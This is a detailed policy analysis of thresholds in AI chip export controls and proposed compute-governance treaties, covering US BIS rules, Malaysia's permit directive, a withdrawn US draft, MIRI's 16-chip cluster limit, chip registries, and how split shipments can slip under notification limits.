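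The operator is best placed to keep this total because it knows its customers and how much capacity each can use. Chip exporters have to rely on what the operator tells them, although BIS expects them to investigate their customers' ownership and business. If a data centre starts with no Chinese customers and later supplies them with more than 12 million TPP, its owner or operator must then obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A notice given only when the chips crossed the border would not cover this change.

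Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not obtain one may face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. An operator with both exempt and non-exempt customers will need to know what its chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

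BIS will consider these licence applications case by case, but it applies a presumption of refusal to applications for chips bought by Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company in Singapore may therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s from a local operator than of buying them for its own data centre there.

### Adding linked data centres together

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could divide a customer's chips among several buildings and keep each below the threshold.

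Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, which needs no licence. If the sites are linked, the operator must count all 900 chips together, and their 14.2 million TPP exceeds the threshold. A digital link is enough, however far apart the sites are.

Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding sites together key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Companies will probably complain that ordinary cloud services meet much of the definition, because operators routinely copy customers' data to a second site in case the first fails, and move work to wherever there is spare capacity. These practices do not mean a customer can train one large model across all the sites, because the connections between them may be far too slow, as with the separate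 groups of 256 chips that BIS considered allowing in 2023.

BIS's test counts a customer's sites together whether they train a model jointly or run separate copies of a finished one. It also includes some customers whose sites share little more than backup files. A narrower test that counted sites together only if their connections were fast enough for joint training would miss customers running separate copies, which requires little communication between sites. An operator can reduce the uncertainty by keeping its Chinese customers' computing on a separate set of machines and limiting the total to 12 million TPP.

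The test adds up the computing power of linked sites, so it does not help much when a customer rents from several unconnected operators, each of which sees only its own part of the total.

### Reports on chips for American companies abroad

The November rule's licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand does not apply to companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption is much closer to a transfer notification than to the rest of the rule, because the sale can go ahead without BIS's approval.

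The exemption appears to have no quantity threshold. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary nor Morrison Foerster's includes a minimum, and according to both, the exemption depends on the buyer's nationality and the exporter's report. If there is no threshold, an exporter would have to report one H100 sent to an American company's office in Singapore as well as 50,000 sent to its data centre in Malaysia.

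A duty to report every shipment avoids the problems of keeping a running total, and a few large cloud companies probably account for most of the chips. But each report records only who received the chips, and an American owner can rent them to anyone, so the 12 million TPP threshold still matters. It applies to all foreign data centres, whoever owns them. An American company in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence before it supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

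### Mixed orders and faster chips

A threshold on total TPP also works for orders that mix chip types. A buyer with 500 H100s and 1,000 older A100s has about 12.9 million TPP, almost exactly as much as a buyer with 92 Rubin chips. A threshold of 100 chips would miss the second buyer.

The comparison works only for chips that the total includes. The Diffusion Rule counted only chips in the upper category of the 2023 controls, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall outside both categories. A company could have bought 100,000 H20s, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, without using any of its allowance. The total therefore kept the main weakness of the per-chip test. A drafter could fix this by counting every data-centre chip above a much lower performance level, while still requiring no licence for small totals.

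As chips improve, a fixed total covers fewer of them. The 26.9 million TPP allowance covered about 5,400 A100s, 1,700 H100s or 190 Rubin chips. A business that replaced its machines at the normal rate could eventually need a licence for what would once have been a small order. The Diffusion Rule's country allocation would have shrunk in the same way, from 50,000 H100s to 5,600 Rubins by the time it expired.

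BIS dealt with this for validated companies in countries outside the partner group by publishing a schedule of limits that rose every quarter. Each company's limit per country was 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027. The first limit equals about 40,000 H100s and the last about 36,000 Rubin chips, so the limit would have grown almost as fast as chip performance. BIS set the limits about a year behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need, and would have had to revise the schedule if that forecast had been wrong.

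For validated companies from partner countries, the rule instead limited the share of their computing power they could place abroad. They could place no more than 25 per cent outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These limits would have adjusted to new chips automatically, but a company could have doubled its computing power in a risky country if it also doubled it everywhere else.

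Whether a threshold on total computing power should rise depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep other countries a year behind the leading developers, the threshold has to rise as those developers build larger clusters. If the danger comes from a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, raising the threshold makes that capability easier to reach. Better software would be a reason to lower the threshold, because it lets developers train an equally capable model with less computing power.

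The 12 million TPP threshold is close to the TPP of the smallest system some data centres would install. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, with a combined TPP of about 10.1 million. An operator could therefore supply one rack to Chinese customers without a licence, but not two. If officials used Nvidia's higher speed rating, a single rack would have a TPP of 14.4 million and exceed the threshold.

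## AI chips: thresholds on the number of chips

A threshold on the number of chips avoids the need to calculate TPP. Malaysia's export rule of July 2025 applies from the first chip. The exporter must first submit a notification and then obtain a permit, so in effect it is a licence rule. A US draft licence rule of early 2026 would have imposed stricter conditions above 1,000 chips, but the Commerce Department withdrew it before it took effect.

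### Malaysia's thirty-day notice

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced controls on powerful AI chips leaving the country or passing through it. According to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025), the ministry said every such shipment of US-origin chips would need a permit. The legal text covers more chips than that statement but requires notice in fewer cases.

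MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires exporters to notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". The term covers supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and doing business with people who do. If officials allow the shipment, the exporter must then apply for a permit and attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

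Malaysia's directive sets no minimum quantity, so like the rule for Schedule 1 chemicals, it does not need to specify a period or recipient for adding up transfers. Its definition of an advanced chip mirrors the US tests of TPP and performance density, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. It does not mention US origin, so it also covers Chinese chips of the same performance. The directive covers any server that contains at least one such chip.

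MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* leaves out the suspicion test. It tells exporters to email a form 30 days before shipping any chip that meets the specification or whose performance they cannot determine. Taken literally, this means a shop has to wait a month before sending one RTX 4090 gaming card to a customer in Thailand, because the card is too powerful for the gaming hardware exemption.

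In August 2025 the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, exporters must give notice only if they suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, but that the ministry might still demand notice in every case. The government's later descriptions favour the broader reading. In July 2026 Malaysia listed the measure with the World Trade Organization as "non-automatic licensing", according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). In November 2026 the ministry again described the permit as compulsory for US chips, without mentioning suspicion.

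A cautious exporter will therefore send the form every time. But the offence is failing to comply with section 12(1) of the Strategic Trade Act, which contains the suspicion test. A company that sent chips to a Chinese firm for ordinary AI work could argue in court that it had no duty to notify. If it lost, it could be fined up to 20 million ringgit for an intentional breach, or up to 10 million for an unintentional one.

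Officials still consider quantity when they assess a shipment. Applicants give the total number of units on the form, along with the chip model, end user, purpose and route. The guideline lists an unusually high number of chips for a data centre "without clear purpose" as a warning sign. Companies with an approved compliance programme may apply for one permit to cover several shipments.

### Missing records of imports

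The rule came under public scrutiny in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials have been investigating the company since 2024 for possible export control violations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia, which requires no import permit. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had since left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

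On 1 December the minister told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new US restrictions because they lacked proper records of chip customers.

This is a serious weakness in a rule that covers only departures. Suppose a company imports 1,000 chips, gives notice that it is exporting 100 and smuggles out another 300 under a false label. Unless inspectors know how many chips arrived, they can't tell from counting the remaining 600 that any are missing. For this reason, the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material record both arrivals and departures. The licence applications and sales reports required by the US rule of November 2026 should help with new shipments, but Malaysia will benefit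 only if US officials share them.

The permit requirement also does not cover chips that left before 14 July 2025, or chips that stay in Malaysia while foreign customers use them online. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users.

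The ministry's November statement gave no figures for notices received or permits refused, so it is hard to judge how much work the zero threshold creates or how many suspicious shipments it has stopped.

### The US draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department sent its draft to other agencies in late February 2026, and the press reported its contents in early March. The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions depended on the number of chips, with Nvidia's GB300 as the reference model.

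Bloomberg and Reuters described the tiers differently. The table compares their accounts, as reported in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*.

| Number of chips | Bloomberg's account | Reuters' account |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simplified review, with some exemptions | Possible licence requirement, with some exemptions |
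| 1,000 to 100,000 | Preclearance before a licence application, and possible inspections | Possible assurances between governments |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | Same as the tier below | On-site inspections as the total approaches 200,000 |
| Above 200,000 | Agreement between governments, with security commitments and investment in US AI infrastructure | Investment in US data centres or security assurances |

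Both accounts include thresholds of 1,000 and 200,000 chips, but only Reuters mentions 100,000. The accounts may describe the same text if the draft had one broad middle tier whose conditions became stricter as orders grew. The department withdrew the draft without publishing it, so the difference remains unresolved.

The reports describe the lower threshold, 1,000 chips, as a limit on a shipment, and the upper one as a limit on the number of chips that one company owns in one country. They do not mention a period over which shipments would be added together. If there was none, a buyer could have ordered 1,000 chips every week. The upper threshold was harder to avoid by ordering in stages, but a company could have stayed below it by building in several countries. TrendForce gives the example of Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs across four sites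 in the United States and Europe. No single country would have all of them, and those in the United States would not be exports.

One reported condition for an exemption dealt with split orders more directly. The buyer would have had to run software that stops the chips from being linked into a large cluster, and the chipmaker would have had to monitor the chips after export. If the software worked, a buyer who placed many small exempt orders still could not have used the chips together to train one large model.

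A government website listed the draft as withdrawn on 13 March, about a week after it became public. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, notes that the posting gave no reason and describes the withdrawal as the administration's latest backpedalling in its effort to replace the Diffusion Rule. An administration official said only that the rule had been a draft and that any discussions were preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A week earlier, the Commerce Department had confirmed that it was considering new rules but promised they would not resemble the "burdensome" Diffusion Rule.

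### What counts as one GB300

GB300 is Nvidia's name for a module with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs and one ordinary processor. But the press reports refer to "GB300 GPUs", which suggests that the draft counted each GPU separately. Each GPU is a sealed package that holds two large dies and their memory. Nvidia mounts each module on a circuit board and sells the boards in racks of 36, so each rack has 72 GPUs.

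Nvidia rates one Blackwell Ultra GPU at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or about 3.8 H100-equivalents. The table shows what a limit of 1,000 would mean for each way of counting.

| Unit counted | GPUs in 1,000 units | Total TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 500 | 30 million | 1,900 |
| Package (one GPU) | 1,000 | 60 million | 3,800 |
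| Board (two GPUs) | 2,000 | 120 million | 7,600 |
| Rack (72 GPUs) | 72,000 | 4.32 billion | 273,000 |

Even with chips counted by package, the draft would have permitted more than twice the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for one buyer. Its upper threshold of 200,000 GPUs equals about 758,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for a whole country. The draft was stricter in one respect, because it would have required preclearance for large orders from close allies, which the Diffusion Rule mostly did not restrict.

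Racks are the easiest unit for a customs officer to count, but they are a poor unit for a threshold because manufacturers can change how many chips a rack holds, and many buyers order smaller servers instead. Boards are also a poor unit, since some carry two GPUs and others eight. A count of dies would depend less on how the manufacturer packages them, but nobody can see the dies without opening the package.

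The package is probably the best unit to count, because it usually appears on datasheets and invoices and an inspector can find it on the board. A rule would still have to define the term. In March 2025 Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the "NVL144", counting dies, but by January 2026 it was calling the rack the "NVL72", counting packages. Under a rule that relied on the seller's use of "GPU", the same rack could have counted as either 144 chips or 72.

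Malaysia's rule mostly avoids this problem because a single chip and a full rack both require notice. However, its form does not define "Total Units", so one exporter might enter a full rack as 1 and another might enter the same rack as 72. Officials looking for unusually large orders would have to check the model as well as the number.

### Chips "or equivalent"

The draft needed a way to convert other chip models into GB300 equivalents, because a limit that applied only to the GB300 would not cover them. Tom's Hardware describes the upper threshold as 200,000 "GB300 GPUs or equivalent", and 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* uses similar words for the lower one, but neither gives a conversion formula.

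Those words make the limit a performance threshold. An exporter selling H100s has to work out how many of them equal 1,000 GB300s, and the answer depends on which feature the exporter compares. The table uses the highest TPP at any bit length, speed at 16 bits, and memory bandwidth. Each GB300 GPU performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

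| Chip | Number equal to 1,000 GB300 GPUs by TPP | By 16-bit speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 3,800 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| H20 | 25,300 | 16,900 | 2,000 |

The choice of metric matters most for the H20. Under a limit of 1,000 "GB300s or equivalent", a company could buy about 25,000 H20s if officials measured equivalence by TPP, but only 2,000 if they used memory bandwidth. TPP is the obvious choice because exporters already have to calculate it. The limit would then be 60 million TPP, and the rule could simply state that number.

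### Counting at the border and rising performance

The best argument for a chip count is that people can check it. Companies already record how many chips they buy and sell, and customs officers can compare a declaration with what is in the crate. Disputes about sparsity or bit length do not change the count. A crate may also contain ordinary processors, but a list of model numbers is enough for officers to identify which chips to count.

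The January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China requires applicants to state how many units of a chip the exporter has shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That count is only an input to the cap on exports, which is measured in the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP).

The main objection to a fixed chip count is that it becomes looser as chips improve. A Rubin chip has 28 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. To hold computing power constant, a limit of 1,000 chips set for the A100 would have had to fall to 36 Rubin chips, or half a rack, by 2026.

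This drift is useful if a regulator mainly wants to spare ordinary business orders from review, since a company that replaces 500 old chips with 500 new ones stays below the limit. But it is a problem if the regulator is worried about what the chips can do, because newer chips are much faster. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 GB300 GPUs would take a little over three years to do 10²⁶ calculations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model, while 1,000 A100s would take about 25 years. A fixed count also gives manufacturers a reason to put more dies into each package.

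A regulator could keep the advantages of counting by setting the threshold in TPP and publishing the equivalent number of chips for each model. A threshold of 60 million TPP would equal 12,019 A100s, 3,791 H100s, 1,000 GB300s or 428 Rubin chips. Customs officers would only have to read the model number and count, and officials would add a line to the list whenever a new chip went on sale. For mixed orders, the exporter would divide the number of each model by its threshold and add the results. An order of 2,000 H100s and 250 Rubin chips would use 53 per cent of the first threshold and 58 per cent of the second, for a total of 111 per cent, so it would have to be notified.

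## A proposed treaty requiring fourteen days' notice of chip transfers

The American and Malaysian chip rules mostly apply when chips cross a border. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would also require governments to report transfers inside their own countries. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs, restricts some research, and checks compliance mainly by tracking AI chips.

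The draft measures training runs by their total number of calculations. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need a report and inspectors' approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. An international agency called the Coalition Technical Body would receive the reports, much as the IAEA receives reports on nuclear material. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

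### Notice, approval and registration

Article V requires each government to notify the Technical Body at least 14 days before "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international". The transfer cannot go ahead until the body approves it, so the rule requires a licence as well as notice. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chips cross a border, both governments must coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt. In a safety or security emergency, a government may move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

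The notice period matches the IAEA's for nuclear exports. Unlike the IAEA, the Technical Body could delay a shipment by replying slowly, and Article V sets no deadline for the reply. Under Article VI, the body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members.

Governments must also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. They have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities, which inspectors can visit. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments update it at least every 90 days.

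Inspectors could use the register and the transfer notices to account for a facility's chips, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Broken chips stay in the total until officials certify their destruction, so an operator cannot explain a shortage by claiming that some chips failed.

The treaty would forbid governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid registration. A company with 40 H100s in one building when the treaty takes effect could not avoid registering them by dividing them among three offices. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger monitored site and use it remotely.

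### Why the limit is 16

The number follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, someone with an unregistered cluster could cross the reporting limit of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would have to run the chips continuously for two years to reach the prohibited size of 10²⁴. That wait would deter most companies, because their competitors would have moved ahead by then, but a patient government might accept it.

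The limit also exempts ordinary people, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the amount to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some universities would have to register.

A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that officials could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Even so, they accept that the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, which would double the training times to about two weeks and four years. The Technical Body's director could lower the limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

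Better algorithms are the main reason the limit might have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the cluster limit fell at the same rate, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, so a single H100 would exceed it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of the yearly factor from three to sixty. The draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training partly to slow this decline.

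Newer chips also reach the limit in smaller numbers. Measured by TPP, five GB300 GPUs or two Rubin chips exceed it. The argument that hobbyists will never own that much computing power therefore weakens as the price of computing falls.

### What makes chips a cluster

The definition adds up the chips' TPP and applies when the total is above 253,440. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of the following is true:

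- they are in the same place
- the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total
- a network links them so that they can work on tasks together

Twenty-five gigabits is about 3 gigabytes, so the connection limit is far below the speed of the links inside a data centre. It is still faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people are unlikely to create a cluster by accident. The test for joint work has no minimum speed, so it can cover distant sites, as the US provision on linked data centres can.

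The November 2025 definition counted only computing power. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that this leaves a gap in enforcement, and recommends a chip registry and an additional limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The revised draft includes the memory limit, which makes the rule stricter for older chips. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s exceed the limit, although they have only a third of the computing power that would require registration.

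Under a literal reading of the test for chips in the same place, a large gaming café might have to register, because about 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards in one building exceed the TPP limit. The draft counts GPUs as AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say that it applies to any chips that someone could configure for AI. But it leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt gaming hardware.

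### "Any transfer" or "reasonable efforts"

Paragraphs 2 and 6 of Article V are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 6 requires notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips. But under paragraph 2, holdings below the cluster limit can stay outside declared facilities without monitoring, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

Suppose a dealer sells eight H100s to an engineering firm across town. Under paragraph 6, the government must notify the Technical Body 14 days before the sale and wait for approval. Paragraph 2 seems to require only that the government make a reasonable effort to notice if the firm later buys more.

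Both readings have support elsewhere in the draft. Article VI forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the Technical Body has not authorised and tracked, and sets no minimum quantity. But the notes on Article V say that the "reasonable efforts" apply to sales above one H100-equivalent, and that the draft does not require formal registration of every such sale. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have registered the clusters, and rely partly on whistleblowers to reveal new ones.

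On the broad reading, the treaty has a zero threshold, like the rule for sarin, so a seller gains nothing by splitting an order. The Technical Body would in effect have a registry of every chip transferred.

The drawback is the amount of work. The research group Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a tenth of them moved each year in consignments averaging 100 chips, governments would send 20,200 notices a year, or 55 a day, and the Technical Body would have to approve each one. By comparison, governments declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. If the annex did not exempt gaming cards, shop sales would add far more notices.

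On the narrow reading, a government gives notice only when chips enter or leave a registered cluster, or when a delivery would create one. This would require far fewer notices, but someone would have to know what each buyer already owned. If one dealer sold a laboratory ten H100s in March and another sold it ten more in September, the second delivery would take the laboratory over the limit. The second dealer would have to rely on the buyer's word, as with the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, unless the government kept its own record of sales.

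One advantage of the cluster limit over a yearly allowance is that a buyer cannot avoid it by spreading purchases over several years, because it applies to everything in the cluster, whenever it arrived.

It is less effective against an owner with several sites. A company that bought ten H100s for each of five offices would have 50 but would never have had a cluster to break up. Paragraph 2 seems to allow this as long as the company does not connect the offices' chips, rotate them between sites or use them for prohibited training. Without records of the sales, officials might not know that the five offices had the same owner.

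A drafter could settle the conflict by writing the notes' figure into paragraph 6, which would require notice above one H100-equivalent. However, a single H100 would fall just below that threshold, because the draft rounds the unit up to 15,840 TPP and the chip has a TPP of 15,824. Any threshold low enough to include the A100, an older data-centre chip, would also include the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a higher TPP. The rule would then need a list of models, or an exemption for gaming hardware like the one in US law.

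### Thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them set thresholds, and three of those limit both processing speed and the size of training runs: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their speed limits into numbers of H100s, assuming that they refer to 16-bit calculations. The last column uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about training speed.

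| Proposal | Training regulated above | Training banned above | Processing speed regulated above | Time to reach the banned size at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | About 100 H100s | 320 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | About 1,000 H100s | 32 years |

The MIRI draft has by far the lowest limit on hardware, but it leaves the smallest margin before an unregulated cluster could complete a banned training run, because its limit on training is a thousand times lower than in the other two proposals. Its limit on chips is therefore less extreme than it first appears. Anyone who thinks 16 is too strict would do better to argue for a higher limit on training, since the limit on chips depends on it.

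### Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that tracking new chips would still work well if regulators had to lower their thresholds. Officials can record each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination, whether the buyer orders 10 chips or 10,000. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and their memory, and governments could stop production if tracking failed. Thieves would need to steal fewer chips to pass a lower threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which tracking stops working.

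Finding hidden facilities gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips can fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that even a site with more than 10,000 could escape detection if its owner actively hides it.

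The MIRI draft's limit is 625 times lower than that figure. Officials could not enforce it by satellite, so they would depend on sales records, inspections and informants. This makes the broad reading of paragraph 6 more attractive, despite the extra work, because a record of each transfer would show inspectors where to look.

Transfer records would help much less with chips sold before the treaty. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Many of the others probably have known and lawful owners, but an undeclared chip would produce a notice only if its holder later sold or moved it openly. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty with three others, thinks newly made chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and points out that smuggled chips may have left no formal records.

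### Registries that record every sale

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would instead record every transfer from the start, in a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers of the most advanced AI chips would report. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, each chip would have a chain of custody, a record of who was responsible for it at each stage. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give companies a reason to check their customers.

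*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes registering each high-performance chip when it is made. A central database would record the chip's serial number, owners, declared use and every transfer between organisations or countries. Outside auditors would check the entries for accuracy.

These registries resemble transfer notifications more than the MIRI draft's rule does, because they require reports rather than approval. A company could report on the day of delivery instead of waiting two weeks, but inspectors then could not see the chips before they moved.

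The number of chips to track should be manageable. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so officials could start the records at a small number of sites.

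Checking the records would take more effort. One option is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location, which gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, but this covers only setup and maintenance. Someone would still have to investigate chips that did not respond, and Ansari notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and are hard to expand. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that some countries would need outside money or technical help.

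Belfield's registry also raises political objections because it would support an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that do not regulate AI adequately. Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips would encourage smuggling, could seem unfair to the excluded countries and might increase tension with China, but replies that existing US export controls already create similar problems. This reply is weaker for a worldwide registry that also covers domestic sales, because companies in friendly countries would have to reveal purchases they can now keep private. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess such legal or commercial obstacles, which could stop a technically feasible registry.

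Belfield suggests that random audits would be enough, since a frontier training run needs a large number of chips. If smugglers obtained 10,000 chips in lots of eight from 1,250 registered owners, an audit of 1 per cent of all owners would probably visit about 12 of these owners. But if someone obtained only 16 chips, from two owners, the same audit would have about a 2 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. Random audits therefore suit a threshold of thousands of chips much better than one of 16.

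## Split shipments and the rules that add them together

Any threshold above zero lets some transfers go unreported, and a buyer can multiply that amount by splitting an order. Suppose a law requires notice once a recipient's deliveries reach T chips in a counting period. If officials count each recipient separately, k recipients can together receive up to about k × T chips per period without notice. With a threshold of 100 chips a quarter, five recipients could receive almost 500 chips a quarter, or almost 2,000 a year.

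This is the most that can pass. A real buyer may get less, because they have to find extra recipients who can pool the chips afterwards. The recipients can pool them freely if the law covers only cross-border deliveries.

### Four ways to divide a transfer

- **By time.** The buyer spreads deliveries over several counting periods. Over n periods the limit becomes n × k × T.
- **By recipient.** Several companies place orders for one user, which raises k.
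- **By supplier.** If each supplier counts only its own sales, m suppliers can each send every recipient almost T. The nuclear suppliers' yearly limits have this gap.
- **By route.** The goods go first to a company in another country, which sends them on. The exporter counts them against that company, so each intermediary works as an extra recipient.

A buyer can combine these methods. With the same threshold of 100 chips, a buyer who splits orders across two suppliers, five recipients and four quarters can get almost 4,000 chips a year without notification, instead of 2,000.

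### Ten thousand H100s under a yearly limit

Suppose a law requires notice once a buyer has received more than 1,700 H100s in a calendar year. The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance was about that size, although it was a threshold for needing a licence and counted purchases by parent company. Someone who wants 10,000 H100s without notice needs six buyers, who can receive up to 10,200 in total. If each buyer takes 1,700 in December and the same number in January, three buyers are enough.

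Counting transfers over any twelve months, instead of by calendar year, removes the advantage of splitting an order across New Year. Adding together transfers to companies under common ownership does the same for orders split among subsidiaries. The table shows how many chips one owner with six subsidiaries could receive without notification.

| How the law counts | In one calendar year | In a few weeks around New Year |
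|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, each subsidiary separately | 10,200 | 20,400 |
| Any 12 months, each subsidiary separately | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Calendar year, all subsidiaries together | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Any 12 months, all subsidiaries together | 1,700 | 1,700 |

A rolling period mainly delays a patient buyer. Three companies could still collect 10,200 chips by buying 5,100 between them now and another 5,100 just over a year later. A single company would need six purchases spread over five years, and by then the first chips would be badly out of date. However long the buyer waits, a calendar count gives each recipient at most one more allowance than a rolling count over a period of the same length.

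Ownership makes a bigger difference in this example, but only if the six companies have the same owner and the exporter can find that out. Six unrelated companies acting for one customer could still obtain 10,200 chips under the strictest rule in the table.

A second limit on the whole country would cap the total regardless of the number of buyers. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, describes the Diffusion Rule's country limits as a way to reduce the surplus computing power abroad that could end up in China, instead of trying to police every buyer. But those limits did not cap purchases under the small-buyer allowance.

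### The three-month nuclear rule over a year

Under the IAEA's three-month rule, a supplier could send another country exactly one effective kilogram on each of 1 January, 2 April, 3 July and 4 October without giving advance notice. Over the year, that adds up to 4 kilograms of plutonium (half a significant quantity) or 40 tonnes of natural uranium (four significant quantities). Two supplier countries using this schedule could together provide a full significant quantity of plutonium in a year.

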